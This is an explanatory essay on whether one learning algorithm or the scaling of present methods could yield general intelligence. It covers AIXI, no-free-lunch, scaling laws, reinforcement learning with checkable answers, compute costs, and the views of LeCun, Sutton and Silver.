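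### Adding actions and rewards

Solomonoff's method only predicts. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended it to an agent, AIXI, that also acts. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. The programs now stand for possible worlds, which take the agent's actions as input and return observations and rewards. AIXI chooses each action as follows:

1. Keep every program that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards so far, given the actions the agent took. Weight each by 2^−ℓ, as before.
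2. For every possible plan, including plans that depend on what the agent sees later, work out the total reward that each program would give up to some final step.
3. Average those totals using the weights.
4. Take the first action of the plan with the highest average, then repeat the whole calculation after the next observation.

For example, an agent faces a machine with two buttons. It has pressed the left one once and received 1 point, and only two programs fit this result. In the first, which is 4 bits long, the left button always gives 1 point and the right gives none. In the second, which is 5 bits long, the left gives 1 point and the right gives 2. The shorter program has twice the weight, so their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3.

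If the agent has one press remaining, it should press the left button, which pays 1 for certain, because the right button pays 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 on average. With ten presses remaining, always pressing left earns 10. Trying the right button first earns 9 in total if the first program is correct, because the agent gets nothing from that press and then switches to left, or 20 if the second is correct. The average is 2/3 × 9 + 1/3 × 20, or about 12.7, so the agent should try the right button first. Since trying things out is part of maximising reward over time, designers don't have to add curiosity separately.

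AIXI includes Solomonoff's uncomputable sum and adds an enormous amount of planning. Hutter also described a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs, but the computation it needs still doubles with each extra bit of permitted length. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, roughly the length of a dozen typed characters. Even if a V100 chip could test one program per operation, it would need about 400 million years to test them all.

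Solomonoff's ideal method supports Domingos by showing that a single principle can in theory learn any pattern a computer program could generate, so the idea of a universal learner is not contradictory. It doesn't show that any fast method comes close. Practical learners adjust the numbers inside one kind of program rather than searching through all programs, and they may never reach an explanation that Solomonoff's method would find.

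The ideal also depends on the choice of programming language, because that determines how long each program is. Translating from one language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits, and a predictor recovers from a bad choice with enough data, since it sees the next digit whatever it guessed. An agent learns only from what it does, so it may not recover. In the two-button example, suppose a different language made the second program 24 bits long, while the first remained at 4. The agent would then give the second world a probability of about one in a million. With only ten presses left, it would never try the right button, so it would never discover its mistake.

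### The no-free-lunch theorems

The preference for short programs is an inductive bias, an assumption that favors some explanations of the data over others. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every successful learner needs one. David Wolpert proved a version for learning from examples in 1996, and Wolpert and William Macready proved one for search methods the following year.

Suppose a learner has to label four items 0 or 1 and has seen the correct labels for three. Of the 16 ways to label four items, two match what the learner has seen, one with a 0 for the fourth item and one with a 1. If all 16 are equally likely, the first three labels don't help predict the fourth, and every learner will be right about it half the time on average. The same holds for any number of items. Similarly, no search method finds good solutions faster than blind guessing on average over every possible problem.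 People have often concluded from these results that each kind of problem needs its own specialised learner, which would rule out a master algorithm.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that real-world problems are not drawn at random. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints the data. The chance that a program can shorten a random string by 21 bits or more is less than one in a million, however long the string is. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in image and tabular datasets, the labels shrank so much that the researchers could reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were random.

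They also found that neural networks have a suitable bias. GPT-3 assigned much higher probabilities to number sequences that came from short formulas, and this bias was stronger in larger versions. Even untrained networks with random parameters were somewhat biased toward simple sequences. In another test, the researchers arranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, as images. A network designed for vision still learned from them, although they had no spatial pattern.

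This answers the objection as a general argument against broad learners, because the theorems concern an average over all conceivable problems, and nearly all of those are noise that no one could learn or needs to. But a learner with a useful bias towards simplicity can still be too slow, or need too much data, on many of the problems people care about. The reply also requires a change to Domingos's wording, because no algorithm can derive knowledge from data alone. It also needs an assumption about what the world is like, and a universal learner needs one that suits our world.

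### Codes that nobody should be able to break

A second objection is that a true master algorithm would be too powerful to exist. Computational Complexity's *The Master Algorithm* (2016), a post on a theoretical computer science blog, points out that circuits made of simple logic gates can represent the models of all five schools. A master algorithm would then have to find the smallest circuit that fits the data. Anyone who could do that quickly could break modern encryption.

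A cipher is a short procedure that uses a secret key to turn messages into what looks like random noise. If a spy collects many messages along with their encrypted forms, the cipher with its key built in is a small circuit that fits all of these examples. A learner that could always find such circuits quickly could encrypt new messages without being given the key. Modern security depends on the belief that no fast method can do this.

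Domingos had invited the objection by writing that an algorithm which learned to solve satisfiability would have a good claim to be the master algorithm. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. It is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

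A reader replied under the post that the algorithm only has to work on real data, and another added that it only has to solve problems people can solve. These are good replies when the question is about general intelligence. People can't break modern ciphers by studying examples either, and we still consider them intelligent. Hard problems also have easy cases. For instance, a fast method always works for satisfiability problems in which no condition involves more than two variables.

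Despite these replies, the hypothesis is too broad as Domingos worded it. The contents of an encrypted file are knowledge, and a spy may have all the data needed to determine them, but no practical learner could work them out from that data if the cipher is secure. Domingos must therefore limit "all knowledge" to what a learner could derive in a reasonable time, and it is hard to say in advance how much that covers.

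Domingos cited NP-complete problems in support of his view, because each can be translated into any of the others, so in a sense they are all one problem. Although a single method could in principle solve them all, Davis observed that computer scientists use probably tens of thousands of different algorithms, because the best choice in practice depends on the details of the problem.

### An attempted proof that learning cannot produce human-like AI

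In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a formal proof that creating human-like cognition is computationally intractable. A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer could solve large cases in a practical amount of time. They concluded that present AI systems are "at best decoys".

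Guerzhoy (2024) restates their argument in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* and explains where he thinks it fails. In the proof, an engineer can collect as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them. She must use these to find a program, within a length limit, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. If 5 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in some situation, random choice succeeds 0.5% of the time, and her program has to do only a little better. This standard is very low, so a proof that no one could meet it efficiently would be striking.

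The proof compares the engineer's task with a puzzle that other researchers had already shown to be intractable. The puzzle supplies examples labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either some small, fast program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. If an efficient method existed for the engineer's task, someone could run it on the puzzle's examples. If it returned a program that beat chance, the first answer would be right, and otherwise the second. An efficient way to learn human behaviour would therefore give an efficient way to solve the puzzle, which supposedly can't exist.

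Guerzhoy replies that the last step changes the data. The engineer needed a method that works on human behaviour, while the puzzle may contain examples from almost any source. Her method could succeed on human behaviour and fail on the puzzle without contradiction. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, human chess players' moves obey the rules of chess.

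To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with other tasks and keeps the mathematics the same. The proof would then show that no computer can efficiently learn to recognise the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, although neural networks have done this since 2012. It would even rule out efficiently learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

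Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any algorithm, so examples of human behaviour include arbitrarily hard computations. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads. They would usually need pen and paper, and including their written steps in the examples would make learning easier. If the examples left the steps out, the task could become impossible for a reason that has little to do with intelligence, like predicting the output of someone using a secret code.

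Guerzhoy's criticism defeats the proof, but it doesn't establish that human-like behaviour can be learned efficiently. He grants that nobody has shown this, and that people may never find the inductive biases it requires. The theorem still shows that no efficient learner can cope with every possible source of data, but researchers had known that since the 1980s.

### Is reward enough?

A learning algorithm also needs a goal. Domingos left the choice of goal to the user, but in *Reward is enough*, four DeepMind researchers (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) argued that almost any goal would do. They proposed that every ability we associate with intelligence can arise from maximising a single reward in a sufficiently rich environment.

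The main example in "Reward Is Enough" is a squirrel that acts only to reduce its hunger. To do this well, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to bury them, remember the places and mislead rivals who might steal them. It needs no separate goal for perception, memory or social intelligence. The paper suggests that even an agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, and eventually found a pebble-collecting company.

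The hypothesis is about the goal, so it is compatible with an agent that uses many learning algorithms. Silver and colleagues add a separate conjecture about the method, that powerful agents learning by trial and error would develop general intelligence in practice. Their best evidence was AlphaZero, which learned openings, tactics and endgames without separate training in any of them. Its only reward came at the end of each game, but a board game is far simpler than the world.

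"Reward Is Enough" also argues that copying people is not enough. For example, many recordings of squirrels gathering nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. An agent that acts for itself can test its ideas and find behaviour that nobody has recorded.

*Building artificial intelligence* (TechTalks, 2021) argues that the hypothesis is almost too vague to mean anything, and that its proponents repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives a more detailed answer. It accepts that rewards can drive intelligence but denies that a single number is an adequate reward, because intelligent beings have to balance several goals.

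Silver and colleagues suggested combining goals in a weighted sum, but this method can rule out a compromise between them. For example, a kitchen robot might have three plans. The first scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 on both. Whatever weights the owner chooses, as long as they add up to 1, either the first or the second plan will score at least 5, while the third will always score 4. No weighting will select the third plan, though it is the only one that offers both some cleanliness and some safety.

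This rules out weighted sums, but not single-number rewards in general. The owner could reward the robot according to the lower of its two scores, which would give the third plan 4 and the others 0. Some preferences are harder to express, such as one in which even the smallest gain in safety outweighs any gain in cleanliness. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions that goals must satisfy for a sum of rewards to represent them. It addresses an older hypothesis about which goals rewards can express, whereas Silver and colleagues' argument requires only one expressible goal that leads to general intelligence.

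Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger point about changing goals. A robot that has learned about cleanliness and safety separately can adapt almost at once if its owner's priorities change, while one that has learned only from a combined score may have to learn again. They also note that animals have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company, which work over different periods. An animal has to respond to pain immediately but can go hungry for hours. Silver and colleagues can answer that evolution produced all these drives while selecting for one thing, reproductive success. Vamplew and colleagues accept this but argue that evolution succeeded by building animals with many goals.

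Neither side's argument establishes how long learning from reward would take. The pebble collector gets a reward as soon as it picks up a stone, but founding a company might bring it no reward for years, so trial and error could easily miss the better plan. Silver and colleagues expect agents to make up for scarce rewards by learning to predict what will happen and by watching others. But they give no guarantee about how much experience agents would need, and they accept that a good enough agent may require algorithms nobody has discovered.

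## The view that scaling present methods is enough

Supporters of scaling think researchers have already found most of the algorithms that general intelligence needs, and that the main job left is to run them on more data and bigger computers. Many of them start from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

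His explanation is mostly about the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the computer they have now. On a fixed computer, about the only way to improve a program is to build in more human expertise, and for a while this works. But the price of computation falls exponentially, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a typical project takes. A simpler program that can use the extra power then outperforms the one built on expertise. This happened in chess, where programs full of human chess knowledge lost to programs that searched enormous numbers of moves, and later in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In notes on the essay, Nielsen identifies search and learning as the methods that have won this way.

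Like Moravec, Sutton ties progress to the falling price of computing, but his argument doesn't depend on an estimate of the brain's speed. It also doesn't establish which general method will succeed, so it supports scaling today's neural networks only if they are general enough.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *The scaling hypothesis* (2020) that computing power and a single learning algorithm are enough for general intelligence. Branwen was responding to GPT-3, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. The hypothesis is that intelligence is just "simple neural units & learning algorithms applied to diverse experiences" at a very large scale. A small network with little data can rely on memorised phrases and superficial patterns. When the data are varied and difficult enough, this stops working, and the network does better by learning whatever produces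 the patterns. Branwen also expected networks that had trained on many tasks to need fewer examples of the next one. In a follow-up, written after several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3, Branwen reported that "the curves have not bent", meaning that performance was still improving with scale along the same trend.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, says he set out his version of this view in 2017, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He defended it again in February 2026 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that clever techniques matter little compared with seven inputs. Four are the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, and the length of training. The fifth is an objective that stays useful at any scale, such as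 predicting text or reaching a goal. The other two keep the calculations numerically stable as networks grow.

Patel put to Amodei the objection that a machine with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Patel loosely attributed the objection to Sutton, who is sceptical of large language models. Amodei replied that the environments are meant to produce general ability rather than to teach each skill separately. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to do things nobody had trained it for, such as roughly continuing a pattern in a list of house sizes and prices. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as its tasks become more varied. He conceded that models need far more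 text than people do, and called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter.

Amodei put the chance of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His main technical doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. By June, he thought this level of AI was likely if the scaling laws held for only another year or two (Amodei, 2026, *Policy on the AI Exponential*).

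### Bigger brains

Branwen compared large neural networks with human brains, which resemble scaled-up versions of other primates' brains. The anatomy comes from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's review *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). Her team dissolved brain tissue into an even suspension of cell nuclei, counted the nuclei in small samples and multiplied to estimate the total. They found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

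Rodent brains with more neurons also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with ten times the neurons is about 35 times as large. A primate brain with ten times the neurons is only about 11 times as large. A rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh more than 30 kilograms. The human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms, which is close to what the primate rule predicts, so in size and number of cells it is an ordinary but very large primate brain. If the difference between an ape's abilities and a person's came mainly from having more of the same tissue, a large increase in quantity can produce abilities that look different in kind.

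Cell counts are weak evidence for that assumption because they don't show how neurons connect, and two brains could follow the same size rule but have quite different circuits. Herculano-Houzel's later work on elephants also shows why total neuron counts can mislead. The African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but about 98% are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Language, long childhoods and thousands of years of accumulated culture may also explain part of the human advantage. Even if scale did explain that advantage, evolution was enlarging a design that already worked in a living animal, and the comparison can't show that present neural networks are such a design.

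### What a scaling law predicts

For artificial networks, developers can measure part of what scale buys. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, the loss on that token is −ln p, and L is the average over tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95.

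The constant, 1.69, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because several different words could reasonably come next at most points in a sentence. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text increases. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, because each token requires about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter.

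Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, then gets ten times the compute. If the developer divides the increase equally between parameters and data, each grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.16.

| | Original model | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Tokens | 2 trillion | 6.3 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
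| Constant | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Parameter term | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| Data term | 0.148 | 0.107 |
| Loss | 1.912 | 1.847 |

The loss falls by only 3.4% because most of it is a constant that scaling can't reduce. The rest falls by 29%, and another tenfold increase in compute would bring it to half its original value. If the developer had used all the extra compute to add parameters, the loss would have dropped only to 1.871. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large but was trained on much less text. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test.

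The exact numbers are less certain than the general pattern. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues found mistakes in the original fit and put the constant at about 1.82 (*Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, 2024). With their numbers, the loss in the example falls by about 0.05 instead of 0.065. With either set of numbers, each equal improvement takes a larger increase in compute than the one before.

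### From lower loss to new abilities

Amodei describes scaling laws as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities". The formula above predicts only the average error on text. Anyone who infers general intelligence from it also has to argue that a model can't keep lowering its error without acquiring the abilities people care about.

The average loss can easily hide changes in particular abilities, such as reasoning. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a difficult reasoning problem, a model that can't solve such problems might give the correct answer a probability of one in a thousand, for a loss of 6.9 on that token. If the model learned to solve them all, its average loss would fall by about 6.9 ÷ 10,000, or 0.0007, which is roughly a hundredth of the improvement in the earlier example. The loss could therefore fall as predicted whether or not the model had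 learned to reason.

Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. If a task requires 50 correct steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones suddenly did well. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that most of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that progress looked gradual with partial credit. This makes the jumps less mysterious, but forecasting one still requires measuring progress on that task.

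The GPT-3-era blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that the loss would keep falling but predicted that little would come of it. It expected bigger models to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but expected this to remain one of their weaker abilities. Language-model systems have since proved major open theorems, so the post was badly wrong as a forecast about AI. However, its forecast was about larger language models, and these systems do more than predict text.

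### New ways to spend compute

One of two additions that changed what scaling meant from 2024 on is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For example, the model makes 16 attempts at a mathematics problem, and a program marks each final answer 1 or 0. If four are right, the average mark is 0.25. The learning algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely, because they scored 0.75 above the average, and makes the steps in the others slightly less likely. Nobody has to write out a worked solution, so compute can replace some human examples.

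The other addition is longer reasoning at inference. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much calculation it can do before producing each token. It can carry out a much longer calculation by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 100-token answer, and about a thousand times as much if it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning.

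OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, combined the two. It averaged 74% on a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised the score to 83%. A few months later, the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by applying only reinforcement learning to an ordinary pre-trained model. During training, its score on the same exam rose from 15.6% to 71%, and its answers grew longer although no one had instructed it to write more.

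Amodei told Patel that Anthropic sees steady gains of this kind on a wide variety of tasks. Performance is log-linear in training time, so each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points. Patel noted that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law like the one for pre-training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had tried to establish one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Using more than 400,000 hours of chip time, they found that success rates followed an S-shaped curve and that some training recipes levelled off higher than others. Any success rate has to level off, because it can't exceed 100%, but a ceiling that depends on the recipe counts against the view that techniques hardly matter.

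The bigger uncertainty is how far these gains spread to tasks that are hard to check. A program can check a proof or run code, but it can't easily judge whether a business plan is wise. Amodei says that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to others. If that generalisation stopped, he expects models would master all the checkable tasks but only some of the rest.

### Three versions of the claim

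The AI researcher Alex Irpan (2024) described two broad theories. Either scaling is enough and will resolve many problems that now seem hard, or developers will reach the limits of scale without achieving general intelligence and will need ideas far from current methods. People who say "scaling is enough" can mean at least three things.

The strictest claim is that training larger models on more text, with no change in method, will be enough to produce general intelligence. In 2020 this was still an open prediction. Pre-training still helps, according to Amodei, but developers have since added so many other techniques that nobody can say what larger models alone would have achieved. The best systems of 2026 don't confirm the claim, because they depend on reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

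A more common view is that present methods will be enough with steady improvements, such as better data, more varied practice tasks and more efficient networks, but no fundamentally new idea. This fits the past few years well, but the fit may be weak evidence, because anyone can call a successful idea a "steady improvement" afterwards, as some would with reasoning models. Amodei has a fair defence in that case, since his list already included reinforcement learning towards a goal. The view is testable only if its supporters name in advance the kinds of change that would count against it. An obvious candidate would be a new way of learning that replaced both text prediction and reinforcement learning.

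The remaining possibility is that scaled systems will themselves discover whatever is missing. Even if critics are right that language models will never reach general intelligence, scaling would then still lead there, because the models would invent their successor. Domingos expected a master algorithm to be the last thing people had to invent. On this view, the last thing would instead be an AI system that was good enough at AI research, even if it was poor at most other work. AI research suits present methods because many of its results are quick to check, such as whether a new training method lowers the loss. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI's growing ability to build the next generation has been the main cause of faster progress since about the summer, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported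 an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legal speed limits to keep this from becoming full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive their own development.

Faster progress on familiar methods doesn't show that AI systems doing research can find an unfamiliar one. A system that had learned to look for quick improvements might overlook the missing idea if it took years of experiments to test, or if it looked worse than existing methods until it was fully developed.

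### Chips, power and money

Every version of this view needs the supply of compute to last long enough to reach general intelligence. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for making AI models run on less hardware, thinks it won't. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that discussions of AI treat computation as an abstract quantity and overlook that chips must physically move data from memory to the circuits that use it. Shrinking transistors improves the efficiency of arithmetic much faster than that of data movement. A manufacturer could easily fit more arithmetic units on a chip, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

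Dettmers holds that graphics chips reached their best performance for the price around 2018. Later gains came from improvements that designers can make only once, such as faster memory, special circuits for neural-network arithmetic and less precise numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the data to be moved by three quarters, but from 4 bits only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit. Scaling laws demand exponentially more compute for steady progress. While chips were improving exponentially, developers could meet the demand at roughly steady cost, but from now on they have to spend exponentially more. In December 2025 he gave scaling one more year, perhaps two. (His title claims more than this, partly because he counts physical work as part of AGI.)

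Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs often use only about 20% of their chips' theoretical arithmetic speed, and inference often uses less than 10%, so better software could get much more from the same hardware. Existing models also lag behind the hardware because developers trained them on older chips, before the newest clusters of 100,000 or more chips were ready. Fu and Dettmers repeated the disagreement in January on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026), where Dettmers stressed memory movement and Fu stressed the performance that software leaves unused.

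Fu is right that there is room to improve, but going from 20% to a perfect 100% would give a one-time fivefold increase in training compute, less than the tenfold increase in the example above. Some of the idle time comes from chips waiting for data, the problem Dettmers describes. Fu's reply is a good reason to expect the limit later than Dettmers does, but a weaker reason to expect no limit.

Figures on chip sales test the deadline more directly. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI had found in June that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre was growing faster,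 having doubled every seven months since August 2024. A year after Dettmers wrote, scaling has not hit a physical limit, but the second year of his forecast has yet to pass.

Growth in total computing power doesn't refute his point about cost, because buyers can get more computing power by purchasing more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, while hardware cost and power use both doubled every year. Performance therefore grew about 2.5-fold a year and spending twofold, so each dollar bought about 26% more computing power every year. That contradicts the idea that price-performance stopped improving in 2018. But about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings, came from higher spending. At these rates, a tenfold increase in performance takes two and a half years, and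 the hardware costs nearly six times as much.

Spending on the largest AI systems cannot keep doubling for long. The leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had $7 billion worth of hardware and needed 300 megawatts. Five more doublings by 2030 would bring a single system to about $220 billion and nearly 10 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts in July 2026, comparable to the consumption of New York state. It also reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point, they have to draw on savings, borrow or find outside investors.

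Revenue could grow fast enough to cover the cost. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, though he expected growth to slow. Even so, Anthropic has been more cautious than its larger rivals about buying compute because, according to Fortune (2026), Amodei thinks a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. Developers commit to data centres before they know how much revenue the next models will bring in, so a company that acted on a correct forecast of general intelligence could still go bankrupt if it misjudged the timing of the revenue by a year or two.

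## The view that something essential is missing

Several well-known researchers believe that present methods lack something that scaling them up cannot supply, but they differ on what it is. If present systems do fall short, that alone won't show which researcher is right about the remedy.

### Yann LeCun: predicting the state of the world

LeCun thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what the system's own actions would cause. In January 2026 he argued that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

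Language is easier to predict than video because a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and can give each one a probability. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, and much of the detail is unpredictable. Suppose a camera films a car passing a tree, and each leaf is equally likely to be bright (1) or dark (0) in the next frame. A model that minimises squared error will predict 0.5, a grey blur, for every leaf. Its average squared error per leaf is 0.25, and more training cannot lower it. With thousands of leaves and one car, most of the error comes from the leaves.

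LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. It avoids predicting the pixels:

1. Split a video into a part the system can see and a part it has to predict.
2. An encoder network turns the visible part into an embedding.
3. A second encoder does the same for the hidden part.
4. A predictor network uses the first embedding to guess the second. If the system is to learn about actions, the predictor also receives the action, such as a movement of a robot's arm.
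5. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the distance between the guess and the real embedding.

Because the system compares embeddings rather than pictures, the encoders can omit the leaves and keep the car. They could also give every video the same embedding, which would be perfectly predictable but useless. One way to prevent this is to make the second encoder a copy that slowly follows the first instead of being trained directly.

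Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was still there, used this design to control robot arms. It learned from more than a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot recordings. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal, predicts the results of many sequences of movements, and picks the sequence with the predicted result closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and then the system plans again. The robot picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. Transformer notes that this kind of planning still works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to abstract goals such as entering a new market.

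LeCun has also long argued that language models can't carry out long tasks because their errors add up. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, a model will get through 1,000 tokens without one only about once in 23,000 attempts. The calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models often detect their errors and backtrack. They have also proved major theorems with very long arguments, so this prediction has failed.

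His argument about the physical world has held up better. In January he pointed out that AI could pass the bar exam, but domestic robots and cars that could drive themselves anywhere still didn't exist. His own approach hasn't produced these either, and it too depends on scale. Oliver Cameron, who co-founded the world-model company Odyssey, compares today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. They need far more data, and the most useful kind, first-person video of everyday tasks, is so scarce that companies pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

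### Othello and the streets of New York

Supporters of scaling can reply that a next-token predictor may build a world model without anyone designing one, because knowing the state of the world makes the next token easier to predict. Two experiments on small networks give opposing evidence.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small version of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Its training data didn't include the board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it produced were legal. The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activity. The best probes got fewer than 2% of squares wrong.

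A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the model's internal activity to match a board with one disc's colour switched. The model then chose moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never occur in a real game. This is good evidence that the model had a representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024 from models trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The models nearly always produced legal turns and reached the destination. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions contained streets that do not exist, some crossing over others at impossible angles. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's success rate from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

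The training data help explain the difference. Li's clearest results came from games with random legal moves, which reach many strange positions. Vafa's worst-affected models were trained on efficient routes, which rarely include wrong turns. Models trained on random journeys handled detours much better.

Next-token prediction can therefore produce a usable world model if the data are varied enough. The New York result still supports LeCun's caution, because a model can handle ordinary cases almost perfectly without having a sound world model.

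### Richard Sutton and David Silver: learning from experience

Sutton and Silver are more concerned with where a system's knowledge comes from. Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is a favourite of people who want to scale language models, but he regards the human writing those models learn from as another form of human knowledge built in by researchers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Silver proposed agents that learn mostly from the results of their own actions over months or years. For example, a health assistant could learn from changes in a person's sleep and heart rate, whereas current training might rely on a human rater's judgment of which advice sounds better.

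They believe more text would not provide this kind of learning, because pre-training rewards a model for matching what people wrote. If most writers make the same mistake, repeating it lowers the model's loss, and a better answer than any of theirs counts as an error. Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say, while an animal learns to predict what will happen.

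In its work on AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, DeepMind trained one network on expert human games and another of the same design entirely through self-play. Imitating experts made the first network better at predicting their moves, but the second became the stronger player within a day of training. Go is an unusually favourable case for self-play, since a computer can easily play millions of games and determine who won each one.

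In April 2026 Silver raised more than $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that has no product yet and aims to reach superintelligence without imitating human data.

Present systems, however, already learn by trial and error, and Transformer credits this with much of their recent improvement in reasoning, coding and computer use. Sutton and Silver were right that systems would need a lot of this kind of learning in addition to learning from text.

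But the systems still get most of their knowledge from human writing, and their parameters usually stop changing before anyone uses them. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues found signs that reinforcement learning mainly brought out what pre-training had taught. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with a single attempt per problem, but the original pre-trained models solved more problems when allowed hundreds of attempts at each. The study tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, so its findings may not hold for the much longer training that developers use now.

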